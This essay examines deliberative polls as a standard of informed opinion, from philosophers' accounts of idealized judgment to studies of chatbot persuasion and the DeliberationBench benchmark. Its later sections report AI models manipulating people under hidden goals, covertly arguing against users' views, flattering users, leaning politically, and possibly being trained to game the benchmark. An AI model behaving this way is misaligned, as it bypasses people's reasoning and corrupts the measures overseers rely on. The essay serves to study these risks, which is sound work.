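Even if a deliberative poll, a simulation and an information experiment all gave the same answer, it could still be far from what people would think under ideal conditions. How far depends on the ideal, which philosophers have described in different ways.

### The ideals

Full-information accounts are theories of what is good for a person. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt argued that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts and to logic. Peter Railton defined your good as what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of you would want the actual you to want (quoted in Shemmer 2011, *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*). What this imaginary adviser wants for itself doesn't count. It might not care to read any novels, because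 it would know how they all end, but it could still want you to read one.

*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) traces the idea of idealized judgment to John Stuart Mill, who thought that if a person fully acquainted with two things prefers one, that one does more for the person's well-being. Theories of this kind concern a person's own good, whereas a deliberative poll mostly asks about public policy, and someone can favour a tax that will cost them money. To fit a poll, the ideal has to cover opinions about policy as well.

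In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls started from "considered judgments," the moral judgments people make when they are calm and confident and have nothing to gain from the answer. People then look for general principles that would explain those judgments. Where a judgment and a principle conflict, they keep revising one or the other until everything fits. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium. In its wide form, people also have to consider rival principles and the arguments for them.

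Fishkin calls the opinions people hold at the end of a deliberative poll "considered judgments". This can mislead, because Rawls uses the phrase for the judgments that reasoning starts from.

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas described an "ideal speech situation", a conversation in which anyone can take part, make or question any claim, and express any wish or need, and nobody uses pressure to stop them. Only the better argument would then change people's minds. Habermas thought that people take these conditions for granted whenever they argue seriously, even though no real conversation meets them. On moral questions, he held that agreement reached in such a conversation is what makes a norm right. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont, who debated this with him for decades, instead treats agreement only as a sign that the norm is right.

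### What a weekend can supply

| Ideal condition | Proposed by | In a deliberative poll |
|---|---|---|
| Know all the relevant facts | Brandt, Railton | Partly: a booklet and a few hours with experts |
| Imagine each outcome vividly | Brandt, Railton | By luck, when someone at the table has lived through it |
| Make no mistakes in reasoning | Brandt, Railton | Nobody checks |
| Be calm and have nothing to gain | Rawls | Partly: the setting is civil, but participants keep their own interests |
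| Make judgments and principles fit together | Rawls | Nobody asks for this |
| Let everyone speak | Habermas | Everyone in the small group can, but the rest of the public can't |
| Argue without pressure | Habermas | Moderators and confidential answers serve this aim |
| Continue for as long as agreement takes | Habermas | No: the event ends on schedule, and nobody seeks agreement |

Organisers do best at limiting pressure, as the low distortion scores in the 21 polls suggest, and worst at giving participants time. Participants in Dallas rated 47 proposals. If they had spent eleven hours in sessions, as participants in Manchester did, they would have had about 14 minutes for each proposal.

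Participants' opinions seem to fit their principles somewhat better after deliberation, although nobody asks them to make the two fit. Fishkin and Luskin report that people's values and factual beliefs tend to predict their policy opinions better after deliberation than before. American primary voters who had deliberated also gave much more weight to the candidates' policy positions than a control group did. Some of the improvement could come from people guessing less, since guesses are hard to predict. The result also takes people's values as given, whereas reflective equilibrium sometimes requires them to change a principle.

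### Can one person take in every perspective?

In a 1994 article, the philosopher David Sobel doubted that Railton's adviser could do its job. *Against utilitarianism*, a post by the writer gwern on the forum LessWrong, reconstructs the argument. Some things can be learned only by living through them, so an adviser who compares life as a monk with life as a politician would have to live both. There are two ways to do this:

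- The adviser lives the lives one after the other. Memories of politics then colour the years in the monastery, and the adviser never learns what it is like to be a monk who has known nothing else.
- The adviser forgets each life before starting the next. Each experience is then accurate, but the adviser judges the lives differently at different times, and it isn't clear how to combine the judgments.

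The post replies that the argument works only if the adviser must never make a mistake, a standard that no ethical theory could meet. We compare ways of living all the time, roughly and with some success.

Connie Rosati, another philosopher, raised a similar doubt in 1995. She compared a life of sympathetic attention to others with a life of resolute obtuseness. To appreciate both from the inside, she argued, an adviser would have to change character so completely that it had no personality of its own left to prefer either. In a review of Rosati's article, also titled *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Norlin (1995) points out that Rosati doesn't prove such an adviser impossible, and that her arguments apply only if "full information" means everything there is to know, not just everything the person is capable of knowing.

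A deliberative poll is closer to this modest version, so the doubts about an all-knowing adviser mostly don't apply to it. Participants compare a few policies rather than whole lives. They also don't have to imagine every perspective alone, because other group members can describe their own. But random groups often leave out people with rare experiences. If 1 percent of the population are refugees, about 88 percent of groups of 13 will include no refugees. Even when a group includes one, the other members hear about the experience without having had it.

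Rosati's other objection, that a person may not care about what their adviser cares about, is more serious for polls. In Norlin's example, someone freely points out their friends' faults. The adviser needs empathy to understand how much this hurts the friends, but the actual person may have no empathy and so no reason to be moved by the adviser's wishes. Similarly, a voter might become more sympathetic to immigrants after spending a weekend with some of them. If the voter had stayed at home instead, they could reasonably ask why it should matter to them what they would have thought after that weekend.

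Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers Rosati by counting a person's ideals as part of what motivates them. This helps with voters who want to be fair-minded or well informed, since the weekend would improve their judgment by their own standards. It helps less with voters who lack these ideals.

### Why informed opinion should count at all

The philosopher David Enoch asked why anyone should prefer idealized desires to actual ones. Sobel explains his argument with a watch. Changing the battery makes sense because the correct time doesn't depend on the watch. But if a person's informed desires make something good for them, there is no independent right answer that the extra information could help them find.

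Sobel replies that information lets people respond to what an option is really like. To find out someone's favourite ice cream, a careful tester would have them rinse their mouth between flavours and would vary the order. This is better than asking someone who has just brushed their teeth, and the tester doesn't need to know the right answer in advance.

Enoch's problem is less pressing for the organisers of a deliberative poll. They want to measure what people would think under good conditions, which doesn't depend on the poll, so they have the same reason to improve the briefing as a watch's owner has to change the battery: to get an accurate reading. The problem returns when someone uses the result as a standard, because they then have to explain why informed opinion deserves that role.

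### Which ideal procedure?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a different problem in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). There are many ways to idealize a person, and they may lead to different values. You could read everything ever written, have many copies of yourself debate the question, or set up an internal parliament in which your conflicting wishes have votes. One of his examples is a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist would call this effect brainwashing before reading the novel and insight afterwards, so it is unclear whether the altruist's ideal self should read it.

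Carlsmith considers three ways to choose a procedure and finds problems with each:

- Pick one that is best for everybody, such as giving people full information. This leaves open what someone should do when two of their values conflict, because more facts don't settle that.
- Let each person use the procedure they currently favour. But people are often torn about how to decide, and they can be wrong about it.
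- Let each person use the procedure they would favour if idealized. This is circular, since someone must first choose how to idealize them.

One response is to hope that the reasonable procedures mostly agree, and another is to accept that some questions have no single answer. Carlsmith thinks a procedure's output has authority over you only if you decide to give it some.

Deliberative polls face the same problem on a smaller scale, because a weekend poll, an assembly over several months and a choice questionnaire at home are all defensible ways to inform people. Sturgis's comparison of a poll with a simulation is some evidence that different methods converge, at least on totals. But these are all short procedures that people in rich countries designed for the same purpose, so their agreement doesn't tell us much about what far longer reflection would produce.

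### How order can matter

Even a single procedure can have two stable results. Suppose Maria has no view on whether her country should admit more refugees, and hears two arguments, one after the other. The argument in favour is that people in danger have the same claim to help wherever they were born. The argument against is that a government's first duty is to the poorest people already in the country. While she has no view, either argument would move her 3 points toward its side. Once she leans one way, an argument for the other side moves her only 1 point, because it conflicts with something she already accepts, so the argument she hears first outweighs the second.

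| Order | After one argument | After both | After weighing both again |
|---|---|---|---|
| In favour, then against | +3 | 3 − 1 = +2 | 3 − 1 = +2 |
| Against, then in favour | −3 | −3 + 1 = −2 | −3 + 1 = −2 |

Maria hears the same arguments in both cases but ends up in favour in one and against in the other. Going over the arguments again doesn't change her mind in either case.

Whether Maria is making a mistake depends on which ideal we use. Railton's adviser would give both arguments full weight and get 3 − 3 = 0 in either order. But in reflective equilibrium, people are supposed to judge a claim partly by how well it fits with what they already accept. If Maria is doing that properly, her ideal opinion $I_i$ has two values, one for each order, and the error of the poll, $D_i - I_i$, depends on which one we pick.

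This could bias a whole poll. If the booklet always gives the case in favour first, every Maria in the sample ends up at +2. Organisers could randomise the order, as Sobel's ice cream tester does. Half the Marias would then finish at +2 and half at −2, averaging zero, and the public would look divided even though the order caused all the disagreement. Comparing the two halves would at least show how much the order mattered. The New Haven experiment randomised the order of topics, not the order of the arguments for and against.

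### From a majority to one person

Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory*, objects to giving groups like these the power to make decisions. Defenders usually say that citizens can trust the participants because the participants are like them. Lafont accepts that a random sample resembles the public before the event, but argues that it no longer does afterwards, because the participants have changed their minds and the public hasn't. The sample also contains a minority that heard the same information and reached the opposite conclusion, so people who didn't take part can't assume that they would have joined the majority. They could read the materials and check, but then they would be trusting their own judgment instead of the group's.

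Lafont also asks why the participants should be a random sample if good judgment is the aim. Organisers could invite foreigners or specialists, or exclude people who are likely to be biased, as courts do in choosing juries. This is a good question about who should govern, but it is easier to answer if the aim is to estimate informed public opinion, which depends on people's own values as well as the facts. A panel of specialists would bring different values.

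Fishkin's reply uses a deliberative poll held in Japan in 2011, when the government was considering replacing part of its public pension system with individual investment accounts. After deliberation, support for the change fell from 69 to 29 percent because participants didn't want to bear the investment risk themselves. Fishkin says that because the reason is clear, people who didn't take part need not follow the result blindly. He also points out that a government has to act on some majority, either the one from before deliberation or the one from after it, and that nobody would convict a defendant on a vote the jury took before the trial.

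That is a strong argument about which poll a government should listen to, but it doesn't show what any particular person would have concluded. If we know only that support in Japan fell from 69 to 29 percent, we can infer that at least 58 percent of the original supporters changed their minds, even if everyone who ended up in favour had been in favour from the start. An original supporter therefore learns that most people who started with their view switched. Among those who weren't supporters at the start, the share who ended up in favour could be anything from zero to 94 percent.

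Smaller shifts leave even more uncertainty about how many opponents changed their minds. If support rises from 50 to 60 percent, anywhere from 20 to 100 percent of the original opponents could have become supporters. Organisers have every participant's answers, so they could narrow these ranges by publishing how many people moved in each direction.

Knowing more about a person doesn't seem to help much in predicting how deliberation would change their opinions. Fishkin and Luskin report that age, education and similar traits explain almost none of the differences in how participants' opinions changed. They rightly present this as reassurance that deliberation doesn't move some kinds of people more than others. But it also means that someone who didn't take part can't predict their own change by looking at participants of the same age and education. The same person's change would also vary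 with the group they happened to join.

Lafont's objection may still be too strong. In her 2020 reply to critics, she says that deference is blind only when a person has no reason at all to expect the group's decision to match the one they would make if they were informed. She agrees with the political theorist Robert Goodin that citizens do not defer blindly to majorities if a proof has convinced them that, under certain conditions, majority rule gives people their way most often. By that definition, a large informed majority gives some reason too. If 70 percent of participants end up in favour, someone who has no idea what they would conclude can expect to agree with them about 70 percent of the time.

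Her point holds best for people with good reason to think their values are unusual, and for issues that split participants almost evenly. A committed pacifist, for example, learns very little about their own informed opinion from a 70 percent vote for sending troops abroad.

The two sides agree more than this suggests. Lafont accepts that a deliberative poll can show what a majority would think if informed, and she wants minorities to use such results to challenge existing majorities. She objects to letting that hypothetical majority rule the actual one. Fishkin's preferred solution is Deliberation Day, the proposal Posner distrusted. In 2004, Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman suggested that governments declare a national holiday and pay every voter to attend a local version of the poll. If nearly everyone came, nobody would have to guess what the public would conclude after deliberating.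 But Fishkin concedes that if only some people came, the participants would no longer be a random sample, so the results wouldn't show what the whole public would think.

### Would participants endorse it later?

One way to test an idealizing procedure is to ask participants about it, preferably months later, when the pleasant atmosphere of the event has worn off. If many of them said that they had felt rushed or that an expert had misled them, this would be good evidence that their opinions at the end of the weekend were far from ideal.

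Approval is much weaker evidence because, as Carlsmith argues, a process that changes someone's values can also change how they judge the process. Someone brainwashed by an event could sincerely describe it as the moment they saw the truth, as the readers of the egoist novel do.

Suppose 90 percent of fair events get good ratings from participants, and 80 percent of subtly slanted ones do too, because people enjoy the weekend and don't notice the slant. If we start out thinking an event is equally likely to be fair or slanted, a good rating raises the probability that it was fair only to $0.9/(0.9+0.8)$, or 53 percent. A bad rating lowers it to $0.1/(0.1+0.2)$, or 33 percent. These numbers are invented, but a good rating will change the probability less than a bad one whenever slanted events usually get good ratings.

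Researchers could make the test harder to pass by asking people before the event what would make it fair, so that the weekend can't influence the standard. They could also show recordings to people on both sides of the issue who didn't attend. The most useful ratings would come from participants who ended up in the minority, because they have the least reason to approve of the event just because it produced the answer they now hold.

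Researchers should also ask participants separately what they think of the event and whether they still hold the opinion they had at the end of it. Opinions drifted back after Dallas, so a participant there might call the weekend fair but no longer hold the opinion they left with. They might have forgotten the arguments, or they might have thought about them for longer and changed their mind. A rating of the weekend wouldn't show which had happened, and in the second case the later opinion could be closer to their ideal one.

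## Can deliberative polls tell good AI influence from bad?

A chatbot can change someone's opinion in ten minutes, without the briefing booklet, moderator or opposing participants of a deliberative poll. Researchers can measure the change by asking the same question before and after, but it is much harder to tell whether the new opinion is better. A few researchers have begun to use deliberative polls to find out.

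### How far chatbots move political opinions

In one experiment, a chatbot argued for Kamala Harris with Americans who were likely to vote for Donald Trump. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, an article from the Washington think tank AEI, reports that about six minutes of conversation moved them 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. That is roughly four times the average effect of campaign advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland in 2025 moved people by about 10 points.

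Newer models persuade people better than expert humans do. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people in Britain discuss a policy by text with either an AI or a human persuader. The table shows how much further their agreement with the policy moved than that of a control group that chatted about something else.

| Persuader | Shift on a 0–100 scale |
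|---|---|
| AI | 13.9 points |
| Championship debaters, after coaching on the AI's methods | 9.7 |
| Championship debaters | 8.3 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

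These effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effects also depend heavily on the setting. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some of 3,160 participants a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 point on a yes/no question, compared with 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points, after a single openly persuasive conversation. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise finds no sign of the laboratory effects in real politics.

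Many people bring up politics with chatbots on their own initiative. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) cites estimates that between 8 and 40 percent of American adults have used AI for election information, depending on the survey's wording. Even a small shift in opinion would matter if it went in the same direction for millions of users.

A standard that uses only opinions would also miss AI's influence on what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that a persuasive AI conversation made people 12.8 points more likely to sign a real petition, but that the effects on opinion and on signing were uncorrelated.

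### Judging influence by its method

One way to tell good influence from bad is to look at the persuader's methods. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines manipulation as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Rational persuasion offers reasons and evidence that the person can weigh. On this view, manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, a "process harm". Any bad change in what people believe or do is a separate "outcome harm".

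Researchers tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, with questions about public policy, finance and health. In two conditions the model had a hidden goal, with instructions either to use manipulative tactics or not to deceive anyone. A control group read cards that favoured one side. The model used manipulative tactics when prompted to, and it changed people's beliefs and behaviour. But how often it used those tactics didn't consistently predict how much people changed, so researchers can't judge a model's effect on beliefs by counting its tactics.

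There is also no agreed definition of manipulation to use when counting cases. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, compares each definition to a searchlight that brings some cases into view and hides others. Under one popular definition, manipulation is always hidden from its target. Klenk gives the example of a health app that reads someone's purchase history and tells them they should be ashamed of the meal they ordered. The pressure is completely open, so a test for hidden influence might miss it. A broad definition can include too much. If manipulation is everything between rational persuasion and coercion, it includes dressing up for a job interview.

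Selective use of true claims is a harder problem. Suppose a chatbot makes 37 claims about a carbon tax, all true and all against it. A researcher who checks the conversation line by line would probably pass it because no single message is deceptive, but the user has heard only the arguments against the tax.

People can't be relied on to notice when an AI is influencing them badly. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly participants felt it had lied. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), AI models argued for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about, and they could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. Compared with participants whose model argued against the conspiracy, those whose model argued for it rated the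 model as more informative and came away trusting AI more. Instructing the model to say only accurate things greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracies, but this doesn't help with a one-sided selection of truths.

*Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI* (Kong, 2025) quotes Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which bans manipulative techniques that impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and lead to "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", if significant harm is likely to follow. Anyone applying this ban has to estimate what the person would have decided with their judgment intact. One possible estimate is the verdict they would have reached if informed, which doesn't depend on the persuader's method.

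### How DeliberationBench works

*DeliberationBench*, released in March 2026, is the first benchmark to judge AI influence against deliberative polls. Its creators, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, argue in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that an AI should influence a person's views much as a deliberative poll on the same subject would have. People who disagree about the right carbon tax could still agree on this standard.

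Hewitt and colleagues took the opinion shifts from four American polls with 2,460 participants in all.

| Poll | Participants | Proposals used | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| America in One Room, 2019 | 523 | 9 | Pay every adult $1,000 a month |
| Climate and energy, 2021 | 962 | 12 | End greenhouse gas emissions from coal, ideally by 2035 |
| Democratic reform, 2022 | 582 | 8 | Use ranked-choice voting in congressional elections |
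| Meta's forum on AI chatbots, 2023 | 393 | 36 | Let chatbots be as human-like as possible |

They then recruited 4,088 Americans online and assigned each at random to one of 12 topics and one of six models: OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, xAI's Grok 4, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1. Participants rated the proposals on their topic from 0 to 10 before and after chatting with the model. Three quarters discussed the topic, and the other quarter, the control group, discussed travel.

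The researchers wanted to see how the models behave by default, so they didn't tell the models to persuade anyone. The only standing instruction in the main condition was not to reveal the model's name or maker. Participants received an opening message, which they could edit, asking the chatbot to be a discussion partner and help them explore their views. Conversations lasted about ten minutes, and participants sent 6.6 messages on average.

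### What it found

About 44 percent of the people who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. Individual answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on the questions about American politics and 1.30 on those about chatbots. Some of that movement is the ordinary instability of survey answers.

For each of the 65 proposals, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average shift after the AI conversations with the average shift in the original poll. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the conversations. The association was statistically significant for the 29 proposals on American politics ($p = 0.02$) and for the 36 on chatbots ($p = 0.01$), and it held within groups of people who shared a party or a starting opinion. The travel group showed no detectable association ($p = 0.46$ and $0.26$). This suggests that discussing the topic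 caused the match, rather than using a chatbot or answering the questions twice.

The contrast with the travel group is a bit weaker than it looks. That group was a third the size of the other, with about 85 people per topic, so its average shifts were noisier and a real association would have been harder to detect. One significant result and one insignificant result don't by themselves show that the two groups differ.

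Unlike the polls, the AI conversations narrowed neither the spread of opinions nor the gap between the parties. The standard deviation of opinions rose by 0.11 on American politics and 0.10 on chatbots, although the rise wasn't significantly larger than in the travel group ($p = 0.07$). The gap between Democrats and Republicans barely changed (an estimated +0.03 points).

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that this could be due to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, but they didn't test it. An experiment in *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for doubt. People in Britain talked aloud with GPT-4o about feminism, and sycophancy was nearly universal in the conversations but wasn't associated with changes of opinion. The experiment covered only one topic and one model.

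A simpler explanation is that a chatbot conversation includes nobody from the other party. But *Beyond argumentation* reports that people with extreme views on abortion, handguns and voter identification became more moderate after a chatbot questioned them in the style of Socrates. The widening may therefore come from the way chatbots normally answer, which developers could change.

Everyday use may divide people slightly more than the experiment did, because many chatbots remember earlier conversations. In the days before the 2026 midterm elections, the Algorithms+Elections Project had 160 ChatGPT users ask the same questions with memory on and off. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party, a tiny difference of about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. These results are preliminary.

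The six models had very similar effects. They differed significantly on only one of the 12 topics, and that difference was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. But only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so a comparison of two models on one topic could reliably detect only a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, which is larger than the effect of Kalla's openly persuasive conversation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that models do differ when researchers ask them to persuade.

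Newer versions have replaced all six models, and nobody appears to have published a replication on the new ones. AI has become much more persuasive in the past few years, so the result for the chatbots of 2025 may not hold for today's.

### What its creators concede

Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Experts have to choose what goes into a briefing booklet, and no choice is perfectly neutral. The standard comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the data come from Americans. An AI might also influence people better than a poll would, and a mismatch would then count against it unfairly. They therefore want researchers to investigate large mismatches one by one, especially any that would benefit the company behind the model.

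In their later post, Kroner Dale and colleagues add that using the benchmark means assuming that opinion changes in deliberative polls come mainly from information, reflection and discussion, and that a different random sample wouldn't have changed its mind in a dramatically different way. They accept that a model could move people in the right direction with faulty arguments or by presenting only one side, so they want developers to also test whether a model makes people's factual beliefs more accurate and represents different viewpoints fairly.

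### Agreement from a shared tilt

Chatbots and briefing booklets could agree because they lean the same way. For each proposal $j$, let $c_j$ be the average shift after the AI conversations and $d_j$ the average shift in the poll. Each can be split into three parts:

$$c_j = m_j + t_j + e_j, \qquad d_j = m_j + t_j + f_j$$

Here $m_j$ is the shift that the merits of the case justify, $t_j$ is the shift caused by a tilt that both share, and $e_j$ and $f_j$ are the errors peculiar to each. If the parts are independent of one another, the correlation across proposals is

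$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(m) + \mathrm{Var}(t)}{\sqrt{\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(m)+\mathrm{Var}(t)+\mathrm{Var}(e)\bigr]\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(m)+\mathrm{Var}(t)+\mathrm{Var}(f)\bigr]}}$$

Swapping the merits and the tilt in the formula leaves $r$ unchanged, so the correlation can't show how much of the agreement comes from good reasons.

There is decent evidence that chatbots have a political tilt. In Frantzi and colleagues' voice experiment, the opinions of participants who talked to a version of GPT-4o with no assigned stance still moved in a pro-feminist direction. When assigned a stance, the model was more persuasive on the pro-feminist side than on the other. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) found that models from several developers were more likely to adopt the positions of left-leaning users than those of right-leaning ones. The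 evidence that deliberative polls tilt is thin. The one test across many polls found no lean to the left or right, though it could have missed a modest one.

Kroner Dale and colleagues find the similarity of the six models encouraging. It would be encouraging if the models were all responding to the same good arguments, but it could also come from a shared bias, since developers train their models on much the same text.

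Researchers could test for this by adapting one copy of a model on left-leaning text and another on right-leaning text, then running both through the benchmark. The study of online debates also found that the political material used to adapt a model can substantially change which users it favours. If both copies matched the polls about equally well, a shared political tilt would be an unlikely explanation. If only one did, the benchmark would be picking up the models' political leanings.

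### What a correlation says about one belief

Correlations of roughly 0.4 would produce the benchmark's p-values if the proposals were independent of one another. Assume also that the shifts follow a bell curve centred on zero. The chance that the chatbot and the poll move opinion in the same direction on a particular proposal is then

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

For $r = 0.4$, this comes to 63 percent, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. The two would disagree on the direction for about 24 of the 65 proposals. Hewitt and colleagues rightly say that noise in both sets of data makes the association look weaker than it is. But even if the true correlation were 0.7, the directions would differ on a quarter of the proposals.

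So someone who turned against a wealth tax after talking to a chatbot can't tell from the overall correlation, whether high or low, if the chatbot went wrong on that question. Even a perfect match on the wealth tax would concern averages, and it would still be difficult to infer one person's informed opinion from a group's.

The correlation also ignores how far people move. If a chatbot shifted every opinion ten times as far as the poll did, or raised support for every proposal by two points more than the poll did, the correlation would be the same as if it had matched the poll exactly. Researchers can easily fix this by also reporting the average distance between the two sets of shifts.

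The score is an imprecise way to monitor new models. With only 29 proposals, a model whose true correlation is 0.4 could score from 0.04 to 0.67. Kroner Dale and colleagues say that zero or negative correlations should cause concern, but that a correlation of one isn't the goal. An ordinary model could score close to zero by chance, and a model that had become much worse might still score well above it.

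### Old polls and tempting targets

A deliberative poll records what people thought after learning about the world as it was that weekend. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration because the facts had changed too much since the polls, and they expect that some of the 65 proposals will soon need new data too. One proposal describes the estate tax as falling on fortunes of at least $11 million, a threshold that has since risen. Another is the bond for newborns, which Democrats turned against in the middle of the 2019 campaign. If a chatbot discusses the bond today and doesn't reduce support for it, the reason may be that the political situation has changed.

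Another problem is that the proposals and poll results are public, so a developer could train a model to push users towards the known answers. The model could score very well on the benchmark with one-sided arguments, and users would end up with the opinions of a few hundred Americans from several years ago. A model might also do some of this by accident if its training data included reports of the polls.

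Hewitt and colleagues say developers shouldn't use the benchmark as a training target. But they would also like it included in model cards, the documents that developers publish with each new model, and companies have a reason to improve any number that appears there. The best protection would be a steady supply of new polls whose results stay secret until the models have been tested. Kroner Dale and colleagues want more polls anyway, to keep the benchmark up to date, and think this is feasible with funding.

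### A stronger design: four groups

Several of these problems arise because the AI conversations and the polls involved different people in different years. A single experiment could avoid that. Researchers would draw one random sample and assign its members by chance to four groups:

- The first group gets no exposure and only answers the surveys.
- The second has a conversation with an AI about the proposal.
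- The third takes part in a deliberative poll.
- The fourth has the AI conversation and then takes part in the poll.

The fourth group makes the design useful because it shows what happens to the AI's influence when people then hear the other side. All four groups should answer the final survey on the same day, because persuasion fades. If the second group answered right after its conversation, ordinary forgetting in the fourth group could look as if deliberation had corrected a mistake.

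Suppose the proposal is a carbon tax, which people rate from 0 to 10, and each group's average has a standard error of 0.15. The difference between two groups then has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.15^2 + 0.15^2} = 0.21$, so a gap smaller than about 0.4 could be due to chance. The averages in this table are invented.

| Pattern | No exposure | AI only | Deliberation only | AI, then deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
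| Agreement | 5.0 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| Head start | 5.0 | 5.6 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Correction | 5.0 | 6.1 | 5.1 | 5.2 |
| Carry-over | 5.0 | 6.1 | 5.1 | 5.9 |

In the agreement pattern, the AI moved people about as far as deliberation did, and people did not move back after deliberating. Good influence should produce this pattern. But the gap of 0.1 between the AI group and the deliberation group has a 95 percent range of about −0.3 to 0.5, so the AI might have pushed people half a point too far. Before the experiment, researchers should decide how large a gap they would tolerate and recruit enough people to rule out a larger one.

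In the head-start pattern, the AI group is 0.6 above the group with no exposure and 0.9 below the deliberation group, and both gaps are too large to be chance. By the poll's standard, people who talked to this chatbot ended up better informed than people who did nothing, but less informed than they would have been after a weekend of deliberation.

The correction pattern is the clearest evidence against a chatbot. The chatbot alone raised support by 1.1 points, while deliberation alone raised it by only 0.1. People who used the chatbot and then deliberated ended up where deliberation alone would have left them. The chatbot's case no longer persuaded them once they had read the booklet and questioned opposing experts.

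The carry-over pattern is the hardest to interpret. Deliberation alone barely changed opinion, but people who had talked to the AI first still ended 0.8 points higher than those who only deliberated, a difference of almost four standard errors. Perhaps the AI made a good argument that the booklet left out. Or perhaps people who heard one side first held on to it, as Maria did in the example about refugees. To find out, organisers could add the chatbot's main arguments to the booklet, with replies, for half of the small groups that deliberate without AI. If support in those groups rose to about 5.9, the arguments caused the difference. If it stayed near 5.1, the order of events or the chatbot's manner would be a more likely cause.

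This design gives a separate result for each proposal, and everyone answers the same questions in the same year. It can't detect a bias that the chatbot and the booklet share, because a shared bias would also produce the agreement pattern. Using booklets by different authors would help with that. The design also compares group averages, so it can't show whether the AI misled a particular person.

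Researchers should also check that the design can detect a bad chatbot by including one they know is misleading. If deliberation didn't undo the misleading chatbot's influence, then an ordinary chatbot's influence surviving deliberation would be very weak evidence that the influence was good. Participants would need careful debriefing, but Costello and colleagues found that corrections reversed the effect of their conspiracy-promoting models.

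The experiment would need about 2,160 people in total if opinions have a standard deviation of 3 points. A group of 400 would then give a standard error of $3/\sqrt{400} = 0.15$, and the two deliberating groups would need about 680 people each because of the earlier penalty of 1.7 for people who share a small group. If first and second answers correlate at 0.7, adjusting for each person's first answer would cut the total roughly in half. That is still more than twice the number who met in Dallas, although only the deliberating groups would need to meet.

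### The closest study so far

Nobody appears to have run the full design. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest experiment. In it, 1,173 Americans read a short neutral introduction to one of three policies: work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), the end of federal funding for public broadcasting, or live facial recognition by the police. For the next seven minutes, some talked to a chatbot, others wrote down their thoughts alone, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Everyone then discussed the policy by text in groups of three.

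All three groups deliberated, so no group only talked to the AI. But participants also rated the policy just before the discussion. Those ratings can stand in for the two missing groups, because at that point the chatbot group had only talked to the AI and the video group had received nothing beyond the introduction.

Before the discussion, individual answers had moved by 0.42 points on a seven-point scale among people who had talked to the chatbot, compared with 0.24 among people who had watched the video. During the discussion, answers moved by 0.55 in the chatbot group and 0.70 in the video group. Over the whole experiment, the change was almost identical across groups, at 0.73 with the chatbot, 0.76 with solitary writing and 0.79 with the video. The average direction of change didn't differ between the groups either. The chatbot seems to have brought forward some of the change that discussion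 would have caused anyway.

This fits the head-start pattern, but it is an easy test. Li and colleagues had instructed the chatbot to stay neutral and ask questions, so it didn't push people toward a view for the discussion to correct. The movement figures also include changes in either direction, even random ones, and equal amounts of movement don't prove that people ended up in the same place. Three strangers typing to each other for part of a half-hour session is also very different from a weekend with opposing experts.

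Before the discussion, people who had written down their thoughts alone took more extreme positions than people who had watched the video. If chatbot users' views do grow further apart, some of that might come from thinking about politics without anyone to disagree with them.

Li and colleagues point out that commercial chatbots are built to answer questions, whereas theirs mostly asked them. Most people use chatbots that supply their own facts and arguments, and *DeliberationBench* examined that kind. No study has yet tested whether such a chatbot's influence holds up when people deliberate afterwards.

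## Can AI moderators or simulated citizens replace the human event?

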